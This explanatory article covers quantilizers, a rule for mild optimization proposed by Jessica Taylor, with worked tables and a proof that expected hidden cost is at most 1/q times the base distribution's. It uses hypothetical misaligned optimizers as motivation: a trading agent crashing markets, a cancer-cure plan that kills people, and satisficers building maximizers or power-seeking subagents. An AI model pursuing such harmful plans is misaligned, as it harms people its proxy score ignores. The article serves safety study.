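# Quantilizers and the bound on their expected cost

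## Maximizers, unknown costs and the idea behind quantilizers

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an artificial agent. It ranks the agent's possible actions by a score, keeps a top fraction of them (the best 1 percent, say) and picks one of those at random. The designer chooses a probability distribution over the actions beforehand, which determines both how much each action counts towards the 1 percent and how likely it is to be picked. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. Such agents can do great harm when the score leaves out something that matters, and a designer can seldom be sure that the score is complete.

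### Expected utility and the maximizer

In decision theory a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action rarely leads to one outcome for certain, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

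Alignment Forum's *Expected utility agent* gives an example of an action with a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25 percent chance of one worth 35, and a 25 percent chance of one worth 45. Its expected utility is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25 = 30.

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing means to given ends) is that a decision-maker ought to choose this way. Critics point to infinite values, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Taylor is concerned instead that, even if the theory is right about how to pursue a utility function, somebody may have written down the wrong function.

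Her example, from the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, is a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only money, so the agent would take a trading plan that crashes the market if that plan earned even slightly more than all the others.

Let U(a) be the utility estimate the agent uses to rank action a, and let c(a) be the harm from a that U leaves out. The true utility of a is then U(a) − c(a). The figures below are invented, but they have the same structure as the stock-trading case.

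| Trading plan | U (profit) | c (harm not in the score) | True utility U − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a broad fund | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Trade on careful research | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Start a panic and profit from the fall | 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

The maximizer takes the third plan. This is more than bad luck. Rearranging the definition gives U as true utility plus c, so an action can reach the top of the ranking by being very good or by having a very large omission, and ranking by U does not distinguish between them. The maximizer does not choose the many harmful actions that also score badly. But the more actions it can search through, the more likely it is to find one whose high score comes mostly from what the designer left out.

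### Goodhart's law at the extremes

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when he observed that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it as a means of control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people apply it to any measure that becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term for cases where someone optimizes a once useful metric so far that further optimization has no effect or does harm. They distinguish several mechanisms, two of which are relevant to quantilizers.

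The milder one is regressional. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates it with a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so this works better than drafting at random. But the correlation is imperfect and the coach has selected for height, so the team will be less good than its height suggests. A statistician can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average.

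Extremal Goodhart is worse. In this case, the proxy is correlated with the goal over the ordinary range of cases but not outside it. A paperclip factory's output is normally a fair guide to its value to the owner, but a factory that produced an extremely large number of paperclips would probably be a disaster by the owner's own standards. Strong optimization moves the agent outside the range in which anyone has checked the correlation. *Embedded Agency* stresses that this may happen without warning, because the proxy can look perfectly sound under weak optimization.

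How badly optimizing a proxy turns out depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, on how the correlation between proxy and goal changes at higher and higher proxy scores. As the tail of the errors grows heavier relative to the tail of the goal, the correlation among top-scoring options first shrinks to zero, at which point more optimization gains nothing. With a heavier tail still, the correlation becomes negative, and the average true value of the selected options falls as selection becomes stricter. These results describe the limit of very strong selection. They do not establish that the errors in any particular utility estimate have heavy tails, which is usually hard to check because nobody has seen the errors that matter.

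One way to address errors in U is to have the agent hold a probability distribution over what the true utility could be and maximize the average. In principle this works for extremal errors too, if the distribution covers the real risks. *Embedded Agency* doubts that anyone could rely on it, because the agent would then search for proposals that look good to exactly that distribution, and the best-looking ones would be those whose risks the distribution misses. Quantilization instead leaves U as it is, errors included, and limits how hard the agent may optimize it.

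### Satisficing and the gap it leaves

The obvious way to optimize less is to stop at "good enough". Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", though the idea goes back to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. A satisficer sets an aspiration level and takes an option that reaches it. For example, someone sewing on a patch takes the first needle from the haystack that will do the job rather than searching for the sharpest. Simon was describing people and organisations that lack the information or computing power to find an optimum.

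Simon's decision-maker takes the first adequate option because finding another takes effort, and the first one found is generally something ordinary. A powerful artificial agent may need little effort to search, and then little remains of the rule except the threshold. Formally, the acceptable set contains every action whose U is at least the aspiration level, and the rule doesn't specify which of them to take. If any action reaches the threshold, the highest-scoring action does too, so a maximizer always satisfies the satisficer's rule.

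Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, develops the point with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Capping the utility does not help by itself. If the utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, the AI can still raise its expected utility by pushing the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 and ever higher, perhaps by painting a great many spare cars. A satisficing rule that permits any plan with expected utility of at least 0.95 is an improvement, since the AI may now paint one car and stop. But the rule also allows a plan that reaches 0.99999999 by extreme means.

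Stuart Armstrong made a similar complaint in two posts, which the *Satisficer* index on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, dates to October 2011 and March 2015. In the later post he imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button. It could also turn itself into a maximizer, which would press the button too, or send out a subagent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All three options meet the target. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, and that if a designer wants it to do the minimum, somebody has to specify what the minimum is.

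Quantilizing fills this gap by specifying how the agent chooses. The agent picks at random among the high-scoring actions, in proportion to how likely each was under the designer's distribution, so an action that was very unlikely under that distribution remains fairly unlikely. MIRI argues that this also bears on the worry that satisficers may build maximizers. Maximizing is a good way to satisfice but need not be a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer will seldom hand the decision to a maximizer if doing so has very low probability under the designer's distribution, however well it scores. *Embedded Agency* is less reassuring, and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds other agents. The two claims are compatible because quantilizing keeps replacement by a maximizer rare where the distribution already makes it rare,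 but gives the agent no separate motive to avoid it.

### The base distribution and the unknown cost

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, written γ (gamma), which assigns a probability to each action in the action set A, the options open to the agent in one decision. An action may be a single move or a whole plan. The standard suggestion is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Drawing from γ without ranking the actions would then imitate a human, with human results. MIRI describes adding the ranking by U as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which U directs the agent towards results that people would welcome, sometimes by novel routes, and γ keeps it close to what people do.

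MIRI gives the example of an AI tasked with curing cancer. Causing people to die of another illness first would reduce cancer deaths, and a carelessly written utility function might rate that plan highly. Human researchers almost never choose such a plan, so it has a tiny probability under γ, and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to pick it, even without a rule against it.

The unknown cost, c, is the harm that U leaves out. It is never negative, so U may overrate an action but does not underrate one. This assumption is cautious, since an action that turns out better than its score causes no trouble. The designer does not know the function c and does not need to. If the designer could write it down, maximizing U minus c would solve the problem.

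The designer does need to believe that an action drawn from γ has a low expected unknown cost, below some ceiling k. This is reasonable to believe of human actions because people already take them in large numbers, and whatever harm they do, including kinds nobody has thought to list, is already present in the world. For example, the managers of a trading firm whose staff have made ordinary trades for decades could not list every way a trade might damage the financial system, but they have grounds for saying that a typical trade does little damage. They are judging the total damage and dividing by the number of trades, which is much easier than judging each trade.

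*Embedded Agency* makes the same point with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple picked at random is very probably fine, even though the picker cannot vouch for any particular apple. Someone who searches the heap for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test lacks this protection, because the rotten apple may get the top score.

The expected cost of drawing from γ can be low even when A contains terrible actions. Suppose one action in A would do a million units of harm and a human takes it once in a million decisions. It adds only 1 to the expected cost. A maximizer that ranks this action highest takes it with certainty and incurs the full million. Ordinary behaviour is safe in this example only because humans rarely take the action, and the maximizer ignores how rarely they take it.

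The same arithmetic weakens the case for trusting γ. We would expect a record of ten thousand harmless decisions even if one decision in a million were catastrophic, so experience alone cannot establish that the average cost is low when the possible harms are very large. We also need some judgement about what humans are able to bring about. *Embedded Agency* lists where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their average error among the questions that quantilization leaves open.

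### Origin of the proposal and its two results

Taylor first set out the rule in a forum post, "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", which LessWrong's *Quantilization* index dates to 28 September 2015. MIRI announced a paper on it that November, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". In a second post, on 9 January 2016, Taylor connected the rule to Goodhart's law. She treated U as an estimate of the true utility that is accurate on average across γ, and asked how an agent should choose if the errors might lie wherever they would do the most harm. The paper appears in the programme of the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016 according to the bibliographic database RankDBLP. LessWrong's index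 describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could readily build, so the main claims about it are mathematical.

Two results hold for a quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of the probability in the base distribution γ, where q = 0.01 means the top 1 percent. The first is that, for any non-negative cost c that U leaves out, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from γ. An agent that keeps the top 10 percent is thus at most 10 times as costly, on average, as the behaviour it started from, and one that keeps the top 1 percent is at most 100 times as costly. The second is that no other way of choosing actions with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility, as measured by the designer's flawed score U rather than the true utility U − c.

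## How a quantilizer selects an action

Both results are about the exact probability with which a quantilizer takes each action, so the description "a random action from the top 10 percent" is too imprecise to check them. A reader could take it to mean the top 10 percent of a list of options, or every option that scores within 10 percent of the best. Both readings are wrong, and a quantilizer built on either would not have the guarantee.

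### The rule step by step

The agent needs a base distribution γ, a score U, and a fraction q that is greater than 0 and at most 1. U(a) is the expected utility of action a, so the selection uses a single number for each action.

1. Rank the actions by U, highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that γ assigns to the actions, until the total reaches q.
3. Give each action that fits wholly within this total the probability γ(a)/q.
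4. If the total reaches q partway through an action, give that action whatever probability is left over.
5. Give every lower action a probability of 0, and draw one action at random using these probabilities.

The agent divides by q because the probabilities it keeps from γ add up to q and need to add up to 1. Dividing them all by the same number preserves their proportions. If one action is four times as likely as another under γ and both fit wholly within the top q, it is still four times as likely under the quantilizer.

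The table applies the rule to five invented actions, for two values of q.

| Action | U | γ | Running total of γ | P at q = 0.5 | P at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Y | 7 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| X | 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| W | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| V | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 2.08 | | 3.16 | 5.8 |

Take q = 0.1 first. Z has the highest score, so the running total starts at Z's 0.01, and Y brings it to 0.05. Adding all of X would bring it to 0.20, which is too much, so the total reaches 0.1 partway through X. Z and Y fit wholly inside and get ten times their base probabilities, 0.1 and 0.4. X gets the remaining 0.5, and W and V get nothing. The expected utility is

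0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.8

An agent that imitates, drawing from γ without ranking anything, has an expected utility of

0.01 × 10 + 0.04 × 7 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.50 × 1 = 2.08

At q = 0.5, the running total reaches q exactly at the end of W, so no action is only partly included. Z, Y, X and W each get twice their base probability, and the expected utility is 3.16. The quantilizer excludes only V, which the imitator chooses half the time.

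All of these figures are in units of U, and the unknown cost c plays no part in the selection.

### What the top q is a fraction of

"Top q" refers to a share of the probability under γ, not a share of the number of options. Z, Y and X are 60 percent of the five options, but they are enough to cover the top 0.1 because their combined probability under γ is more than 0.1.

How close an action's score is to the best score doesn't matter either. At q = 0.1 the agent is most likely to take X, which scores 4, even though Z scores 10. If we raised Z's score from 10 to 10 million, the ranking would stay the same and so would every probability in the table. An overestimated score, however large, can therefore change the probabilities only by changing the ranking.

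An error that changes the ranking does matter. Suppose the designer's score overrated V so badly that V ranked first. V has probability 0.5 under γ, which more than fills the top 0.1, so the agent would take V every time. That would be a poor result, but the agent would still take V only twice as often as the imitator does.

The quantilizer takes Z ten times as often as the imitator does. If it instead chose among the top-q actions Z, Y and X with equal chances, it would take Z a third of the time, about 33 times as often as the imitator. An action's probability ratio, P(a)/γ(a), is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. At q = 0.1 the ratio is 10 for Z and Y, 3.33 for X, and 0 for W and V. Carey (2019) proves as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer's ratio never exceeds 1/q, and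 the bound on expected cost follows from this.

Counting by probability also deals with near-duplicates. Suppose there are a thousand trivially different ways of doing Z, and the agent lists each as a separate action. They have to share Z's 0.01 between them, so together they still come up one time in ten. A rule that drew from the top 10 percent of the list would behave very differently. The list would now have 1,004 entries, variants of Z would fill its top hundred places, and the agent would do some version of Z every time. (This assumes that γ is fixed beforehand and that the agent can't shift probability towards the variants by inventing more of them.)

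The two ways of counting agree only when γ gives every action the same probability. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, analyse a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, alongside maximizers, satisficers and other decision rules. They prove that for most ways of assigning utilities to outcomes, all of these rules tend to choose from the larger of two sets of outcomes, which can mean staying alive or keeping options open. A uniform γ contains no information about what people ordinarily do, so it provides none of the caution that a human base distribution is meant to supply.

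### The formula and the treatment of ties

To write the rule as a formula, we need two running totals for each action a:

G(a) = the probability under γ of all actions that score strictly higher than a

H(a) = the probability under γ of all actions that score at least as high as a, including a itself

Every action then falls into one of three cases.

| Position of the action | Condition | P(a) |
|---|---|---|
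| Below the cutoff | G(a) ≥ q | 0 |
| Inside the top q | H(a) ≤ q | γ(a)/q |
| On the cutoff | G(a) < q < H(a) | (γ(a)/q) × (q − G(a))/(H(a) − G(a)) |

An action is below the cutoff if the actions that score higher than it have a total probability of at least q under the base distribution. It is inside the top q fraction if all the actions that score at least as well, including the action itself, have a total probability of at most q.

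For an action on the cutoff, the formula also accounts for how much of the action fits. Better actions leave q − G(a) of probability to fill. The actions with this score have a total probability of H(a) − G(a), so the last fraction in the formula is the share of them that the agent can keep. For X at q = 0.1, 0.05 is left to fill and X has probability 0.15, so a third of it fits. The agent therefore selects X with probability (0.15/0.1) × 1/3 = 0.5, as in the table.

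Taylor's 2015 post defines the quantilizer with the same three cases and explains that the last one handles ties. Suppose that q is 0.1, the best actions have a total probability of 0.06 under γ, and two actions S and T tie for the next-highest score. Let γ(S) be 0.07 and γ(T) be 0.01. Only 0.04 of their combined 0.08 fits within q, and the ranking doesn't favor either action. The formula keeps half of each and divides by q, so S gets a probability of 0.35 and T gets 0.05. Splitting the remaining 0.4 evenly would give each action 0.2. T would then be 20 times as likely as under γ, but q = 0.1 permits a ratio of at most 10.

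Other definitions handle ties differently. Carey, following Taylor's 2016 paper, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. If S comes first, S gets probability 0.4 and T gets none; if T comes first, T gets 0.1 and S gets 0.3. Turner and Tadepalli divide the probability in proportion to γ. They note that this differs from Carey's definition and the 2016 paper's, though Taylor had also divided it this way in 2015.

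Taylor considered the details not especially important. They don't affect expected utility, because S and T have the same score and any division between them gives the same total. They could affect the actual harm, since two actions with equal U may have very different c. But all of these definitions keep every ratio at or below 1/q, so the choice between them doesn't affect the guarantee.

Anyone programming the formula from Taylor's 2015 post needs to correct it for the case where the running total lands exactly on q, as it does in the table at q = 0.5. Taylor puts an action below the cutoff only if G(a) is strictly greater than q, and inside only if H(a) is strictly less than q. The formula for the remaining actions divides by their combined probability. W and V then both count as on the cutoff, W gets only 0.225, and the probabilities add up to 0.625. With the conditions given above,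 W is inside, V is below, and the total is 1.

### From imitation to the best available action

At q = 1, the top fraction is the whole distribution, so every action keeps its base probability and the quantilizer is an imitator. As q falls, actions drop out one by one, starting with the lowest-scoring. In the table, V is gone by q = 0.5, W by 0.2, X by 0.05 and Y by 0.01. Expected utility at these values is 3.16, 4.9, 7.6 and 10.

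Once q falls to 0.01, the agent takes Z every time, and lowering q further changes nothing. At q = 0.001, for example, Z alone more than fills the top fraction, so its probability is still 1 and its ratio is still 100, although 1/q is now 1,000. 1/q is therefore an upper limit on the ratio that a particular quantilizer may not reach.

Taylor's post describes a quantilizer with q = 0 as a maximizer. Because the formula divides by q, this must mean the limit as q approaches zero. Carey describes that limit slightly differently, as an agent that takes the best action in the support of the base distribution γ (the actions to which γ gives nonzero probability). If we added a sixth action with a score of 1,000 and a probability of exactly 0 under γ, a maximizer would take it, but no quantilizer would, however small its q.

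The difference may be slight in practice. A model trained to imitate people will often assign a tiny probability to nearly every action, including ones no person has ever taken. If the sixth action had a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, a quantilizer with q at or below one in a billion would take it every time. A designer who wants to rule an action out has to make sure that γ gives it zero probability.

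If the actions form a continuum, there may be no single best action. In a simple game from Taylor, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and γ is uniform. The agent picks uniformly from the top q, which is the interval from 1 − q to 1, so its expected utility is 1 − q/2. At q = 0.125 it names a number between 0.875 and 1 and gets 0.9375 on average, compared with 0.5 for an imitator. No individual number has a positive probability, so the agent never has to include only part of an action's probability, and the interval keeps shrinking as q does.

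### Selecting by sampling

To apply the rule exactly, the agent needs a list of every action with its score and probability. That is easy for five actions, but nobody could list every possible email or research plan. A designer may still be able to draw from γ without the list, for instance by training a model on human work and sampling attempts from it.

In the sampled version of the rule, the agent draws n actions from γ, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the best m, so q is about m/n. The agent doesn't need to know γ(a) for any action, because actions that are common under γ turn up often in the sample. When m = 1, the agent takes the best of its n draws, which is known as best-of-n sampling.

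Suppose the agent makes 100 draws from the distribution in the table and keeps the best 10. On average it will draw one Z, four Ys, fifteen Xs, thirty Ws and fifty Vs. In such a sample, the best ten are the Z, the four Ys and five of the Xs, which are the same proportions as under the exact rule (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5). Real samples vary. About 37 percent contain no Z, while others contain two or three. These differences largely average out, and the expected utility is 5.79, compared with 5.8 for the exact rule.

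Smaller samples are less accurate. With 20 draws and the best 2 kept, q is nominally still 0.1, but expected utility falls to 5.58. The agent also takes W about 4 percent of the time, because some samples contain fewer than two actions better than W. The exact rule never takes W. The cost guarantee still holds for the sampled version, with n/m in place of 1/q.

A designer who knows the threshold score can avoid the error. Carey defines the threshold as the lowest score such that the actions scoring above it have a total probability of at most q under γ. In the table, the threshold for q = 0.1 is 4, the score of X. The agent can draw actions one at a time, accept any that scores above 4, accept X with probability 1/3, and reject everything else. The first action it accepts has exactly the probabilities in the table. The designer would normally have to estimate the threshold from an earlier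 sample, which reintroduces some error.

### The cost of a small q

Both procedures need about 1/q draws for each action the agent takes, because only a fraction q of the draws is good enough. That is 10 draws at q = 0.1, 100 at q = 0.01 and a million at q = 0.000001. The agent also has to score every draw. If the actions are research plans, predicting how well each plan would turn out could take far more computing than producing the plan.

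This is practical for moderate values of q, but not for tasks where actions drawn from the base distribution almost never succeed. If one human-like attempt in a trillion would solve some problem, q has to be around one in a trillion for the agent to solve it reliably. At a thousand attempts per second, a success would take about 32 years. Ordinary optimizers instead use the structure of the problem, for example by improving a partial solution step by step, and can reach actions that random drawing would practically never produce. But an optimizer that does this no longer finds actions with the frequencies that γ assigns, and those frequencies keep the ratios below 1/q.

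In the comments on Taylor's 2015 post, one commenter saw no algorithm that could draw from the top q in general in a reasonable time. Training a system to do it also looked hard, because developers train a model by measuring how well it does on some objective, and here the objective involves an unknown cost. Even if one of the models they could train were a good quantilizer, they would have no ordinary way of finding it.

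The reply was that sampling works if q is not too low, although scoring 1/q samples might take a lot of computation. The commenter answered that they were worried about cases where drawing that many samples is too slow and the AI has to carry out a real search. Sampling doesn't help in those cases, which are also where a very capable system would be most useful.

The reply had also suggested replacing the sampling with an adversarial game. The AI chooses an action, and a second system bets, at fixed odds, that the action came from the AI and not from the base distribution γ. If the AI makes some action much more likely than γ does, the second system can profit by betting whenever that action appears. An AI trained to avoid losing these bets therefore has to stay fairly close to γ, and the odds determine how close.

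This resembled the commenter's proposal to train the quantilizer and an adversarial cost function side by side. Such a system could search for good actions instead of waiting for them to come up by chance. However, the commenter noted that it would be protected only against cost functions that the adversary can learn, whereas the original guarantee covers every non-negative cost. If the AI came to favour some rare and harmful action in a way that the adversary couldn't detect, the training would not discourage it.

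In his experiments, Carey instead ranks recorded human attempts at a video game or a simulated control task by score, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a neural network to imitate only those. The network can then act without drawing and rejecting candidates at every decision, but training it requires many recordings because a small q discards most of them. Carey had 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb out from between two hills, and 380 at a pinball game. At q = 0.01, the smallest fraction he tried, about nine attempts remain for the first task and four for the second. He points out that the recordings are only a sample from the base distribution and that the network only approximates the selected part of it, so the theoretical guarantee may not hold for the trained system.

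None of these methods has solved the problem. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one proponent of the approach called the quantilizer a cool idea but considered how to train one an open problem.

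## The bound on expected cost and its proof

A policy's expected unknown cost is the average of c over the actions it might take, weighted by their probabilities. For a quantilizer P and its base distribution γ, the two averages are

E_P[c] = Σ P(a) × c(a)

E_γ[c] = Σ γ(a) × c(a)

where both sums run over every action in A. The theorem is that, for every cost function c that is never negative,

E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c]

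A designer who assumes that ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of at most k can therefore conclude that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most k/q. Carey states the result in terms of expected true utility, which is at least E_P[U] − k/q when U is never below an action's true utility. If E_γ[c] is 0, meaning that people never do any of the harm that U leaves out, then a quantilizer built on their behaviour never does any either, however small its q.

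### The proof

The proof has two steps. The first is to show that P(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every action a. This follows from the formula for P(a), which equals 0, γ(a)/q or, for an action on the cutoff, a fraction of γ(a)/q.

Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and so needs a slightly different argument for the action a at the cutoff. This action gets whatever probability the higher-ranked actions leave over. Under γ, a and the higher-ranked actions have a total probability of at least q, so the higher-ranked actions alone fall short of q by at most γ(a). Dividing this shortfall by q gives the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, which is therefore at most γ(a)/q.

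The second step is to multiply both sides of P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a):

P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × γ(a) × c(a)

The theorem requires that c is never negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Adding up these inequalities over all the actions gives E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c], which is the bound we wanted to prove.

The case q = 0.1 shows why the bound holds. One time in ten, an imitator draws an action from the top tenth of γ, just as the quantilizer always does. These draws contribute a tenth of the quantilizer's expected cost to the imitator's expected cost. The imitator's other draws can only add to this, since no action has a negative cost. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times the imitator's.

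Taylor's 2015 post describes a policy of this kind as one that fits under the base distribution. If we drew γ as a bar chart and made every bar ten times taller, the bars of a 0.1-quantilizer would all fit inside these taller bars. Taylor took the idea from an earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about systems that learn a concept from examples and then misjudge edge cases. The training examples cover a domain in which people can judge confidently, and the earlier post's partial solution is to compare the system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution. Taylor turned that comparison into a limit on cost.

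### Why a bad ranking does not break the bound

Neither step of the proof uses the utility estimate U. U determines the order of the actions, but P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q holds for any order. The designer could rank the actions by a badly mistaken score, or alphabetically, and the expected cost would still be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound holds even if an intruder who knows c rigs the scores to do as much harm as possible.

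Suppose that, in the five-action table, Z has an unknown cost of 100, W has a cost of 10, and the other actions are harmless. An imitator takes Z with probability 0.01 and W with probability 0.30, so the base cost is 1 + 3 = 4. An intruder who wants to maximize the harm ranks Z first and W second. At q = 0.1, the agent then takes Z with probability 0.1 and W with probability 0.9, so its expected cost is 10 + 9 = 19. This is higher than the expected cost of 10 under the original ranking, but below the bound of 40. The agent's expected utility, measured by the original scores, also falls from 5.8 to 2.8.

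The intruder in this example can change only the scores. Someone who could change γ or the code that draws the action could make the agent do anything.

If c is defined as the harm that U leaves out, an error in U also changes c. Suppose a bug raises V's score from 1 to 1,000 without changing its true utility. The gap between V's score and its true utility grows by 999, and because an imitator takes V half the time, E_γ[c] grows by about 500. The bound still holds, but it is ten times E_γ[c], so it rises by about 5,000.

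To avoid this, Taylor's post suggests defining an action's cost as how much worse it is than doing nothing, according to what the designer really values, or zero if it is no worse. The bug does not affect this cost, because it does not make V more harmful. However, U − c is then no longer the true utility. An overrated but harmless action has no cost, so the bound limits the harm the agent does but does not protect the designer against disappointment. The theorem holds under either definition because it holds for any non-negative function of the action. For an agent whose scores may be corrupt, the comparison with doing nothing is more informative.

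### Costs in the five-action table

The next table shows several ways of assigning costs to the five actions. As before, Z, Y, X, W and V have probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 under γ, and the 0.1-quantilizer takes the first three with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Unknown cost | Imitator | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Bound at q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on Z | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
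| 20 on X | 3 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 on W | 3 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 on every action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

When all the cost is on Z, both quantilizers reach their bounds exactly. A quantilizer does this whenever all the cost is on actions that lie entirely inside the top q, because it takes each of those actions exactly 1/q times as often as the imitator does. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no smaller factor holds for these quantilizers without further assumptions about c.

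In the other rows, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is below its bound. It takes X only 3.33 times as often as the imitator does, because only a third of X's probability fits in the top 0.1. It never takes W, so a cost on W affects the imitator but not the quantilizer. When every action has the same cost, every policy has the same expected cost.

An exact formula covers all four rows. Let s be the share of the base distribution's expected cost that comes from its top q. Then

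E_P[c] = (s/q) × E_γ[c]

If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part within the top tenth counts towards s. If all the cost is on X, s is 1/3 and the multiplier is (1/3)/0.1 = 3.33. If every action has the same cost, the top tenth accounts for a tenth of the expected cost, so s is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1. The theorem follows from this formula using only the fact that s can't be more than 1.

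So 1/q is a worst case. Forecasting the actual increase in expected cost would require an estimate of s, which depends on how harm is related to score. If hidden harm comes mostly from careless work that also scores badly, s is below q and the quantilizer is safer than the people it learned from, but if high scores tend to come from cutting corners that U doesn't measure, s is above q. Extremal Goodhart is a reason to worry about the second possibility, especially at small q, where all the agent's actions come from the extreme end of the ranking. But even if the top 10 percent of actions accounted for 30 percent of all the harm, a 0.1-quantilizer would have three times the imitator's expected cost, rather than the worst-case ten times.

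The maximizer has zero expected cost in the middle rows only because Z happens to be harmless there. When Z is the only harmful action, the maximizer's expected cost is 100 times the base cost.

All these figures are averages. In the top row, the 0.1-quantilizer does no harm 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it takes Z and does 100 units of harm, just as much as the maximizer does when it takes Z.

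### The probability of a catastrophe

For some harms, a designer has no sensible number to put on c. How many units is a pandemic worth? The theorem has a version that does not require one. Let B be the set of catastrophic actions, and let c be 1 for every action in B and 0 for every other action. The expected cost of a policy is then simply the probability that it takes an action in B, and the theorem becomes

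P(B) ≤ γ(B)/q

Quantilizing multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by at most 1/q. If a person would take a catastrophic action once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer takes one at most once in ten thousand. The inequality holds for every choice of B at once, so nobody has to list the actions in B or say how bad they are.

An ordinary action may have a small chance of ending in disaster. To include such risks, we can let c(a) be the probability that action a leads to a catastrophe. The expected cost is then the overall probability of a catastrophe, taking into account both the agent's random choice and the uncertain result of its action. This probability too rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

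We can also choose a level of harm, t, and let B contain every action that does more harm than t. For every t, the chance of exceeding it is then at most 1/q times what it was under γ. So a quantilizer can't keep its average cost down by doing less minor harm while becoming thousands of times more likely to do something terrible, unless q is below one in a thousand.

The inequality is useful only when γ(B) is well below q. If 2 percent of ordinary behaviour is catastrophic, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 0.02/0.01 = 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound rules nothing out, and every action in the top 1 percent might be catastrophic. A designer who wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand with q = 0.01 needs to be confident that it is below one in a hundred thousand under γ.

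### The bound for the sampled version

The sampled version of the rule picks at random from the best m of n draws. The bound holds for this version without approximation, with n/m in place of 1/q, even when n is small and the sampled rule only roughly matches the exact one.

To prove it, call the costs of the n draws c₁ to cₙ. The agent picks each of the m kept draws with equal probability, so its expected cost for that sample is the total cost of those m draws divided by m. The discarded draws have costs of zero or more, and putting them back can't reduce the total:

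(total cost of the m kept draws)/m ≤ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)/m

Each draw from γ has expected cost E_γ[c], so the expected total cost of all n draws is n × E_γ[c]. The agent's expected cost is therefore at most (n/m) × E_γ[c].

An unrepresentative sample affects which actions rank highest, but as with the exact rule, the proof doesn't use the ranking. It therefore holds even when the scores are noisy or wrong. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one, taken by itself, follows γ.

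With 20 draws, the best 2 kept and a cost of 100 on Z, the expected cost is 9.95, just under the bound of 10. If the cost is instead 10 on W, the expected cost is about 0.4, compared with zero under the exact rule and a bound of 30. The bound applies to the average over possible samples, so the expected cost for a particular sample can exceed it. For example, with 100 draws, the best 10 kept and a cost of 100 on Z, a sample containing two Zs gives the agent a 20 percent chance of taking one, for an expected cost of 20. The many samples with no Z offset such samples in the average.

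The number of draws must be fixed in advance, because an agent that kept drawing until it found a Z would always take Z, which would make it a maximizer. If the agent instead accepts or rejects draws one at a time, the cost factor depends on the fraction of draws it accepts. Suppose the designer sets the threshold slightly too high in the five-action table, and the agent accepts Z and Y but never X. It then accepts 5 percent of draws instead of 10 and takes Z and Y 20 times as often as the imitator, so its cost factor is 20. An error in the threshold can therefore weaken the guarantee. A fixed sample of n avoids this risk because it uses no threshold.

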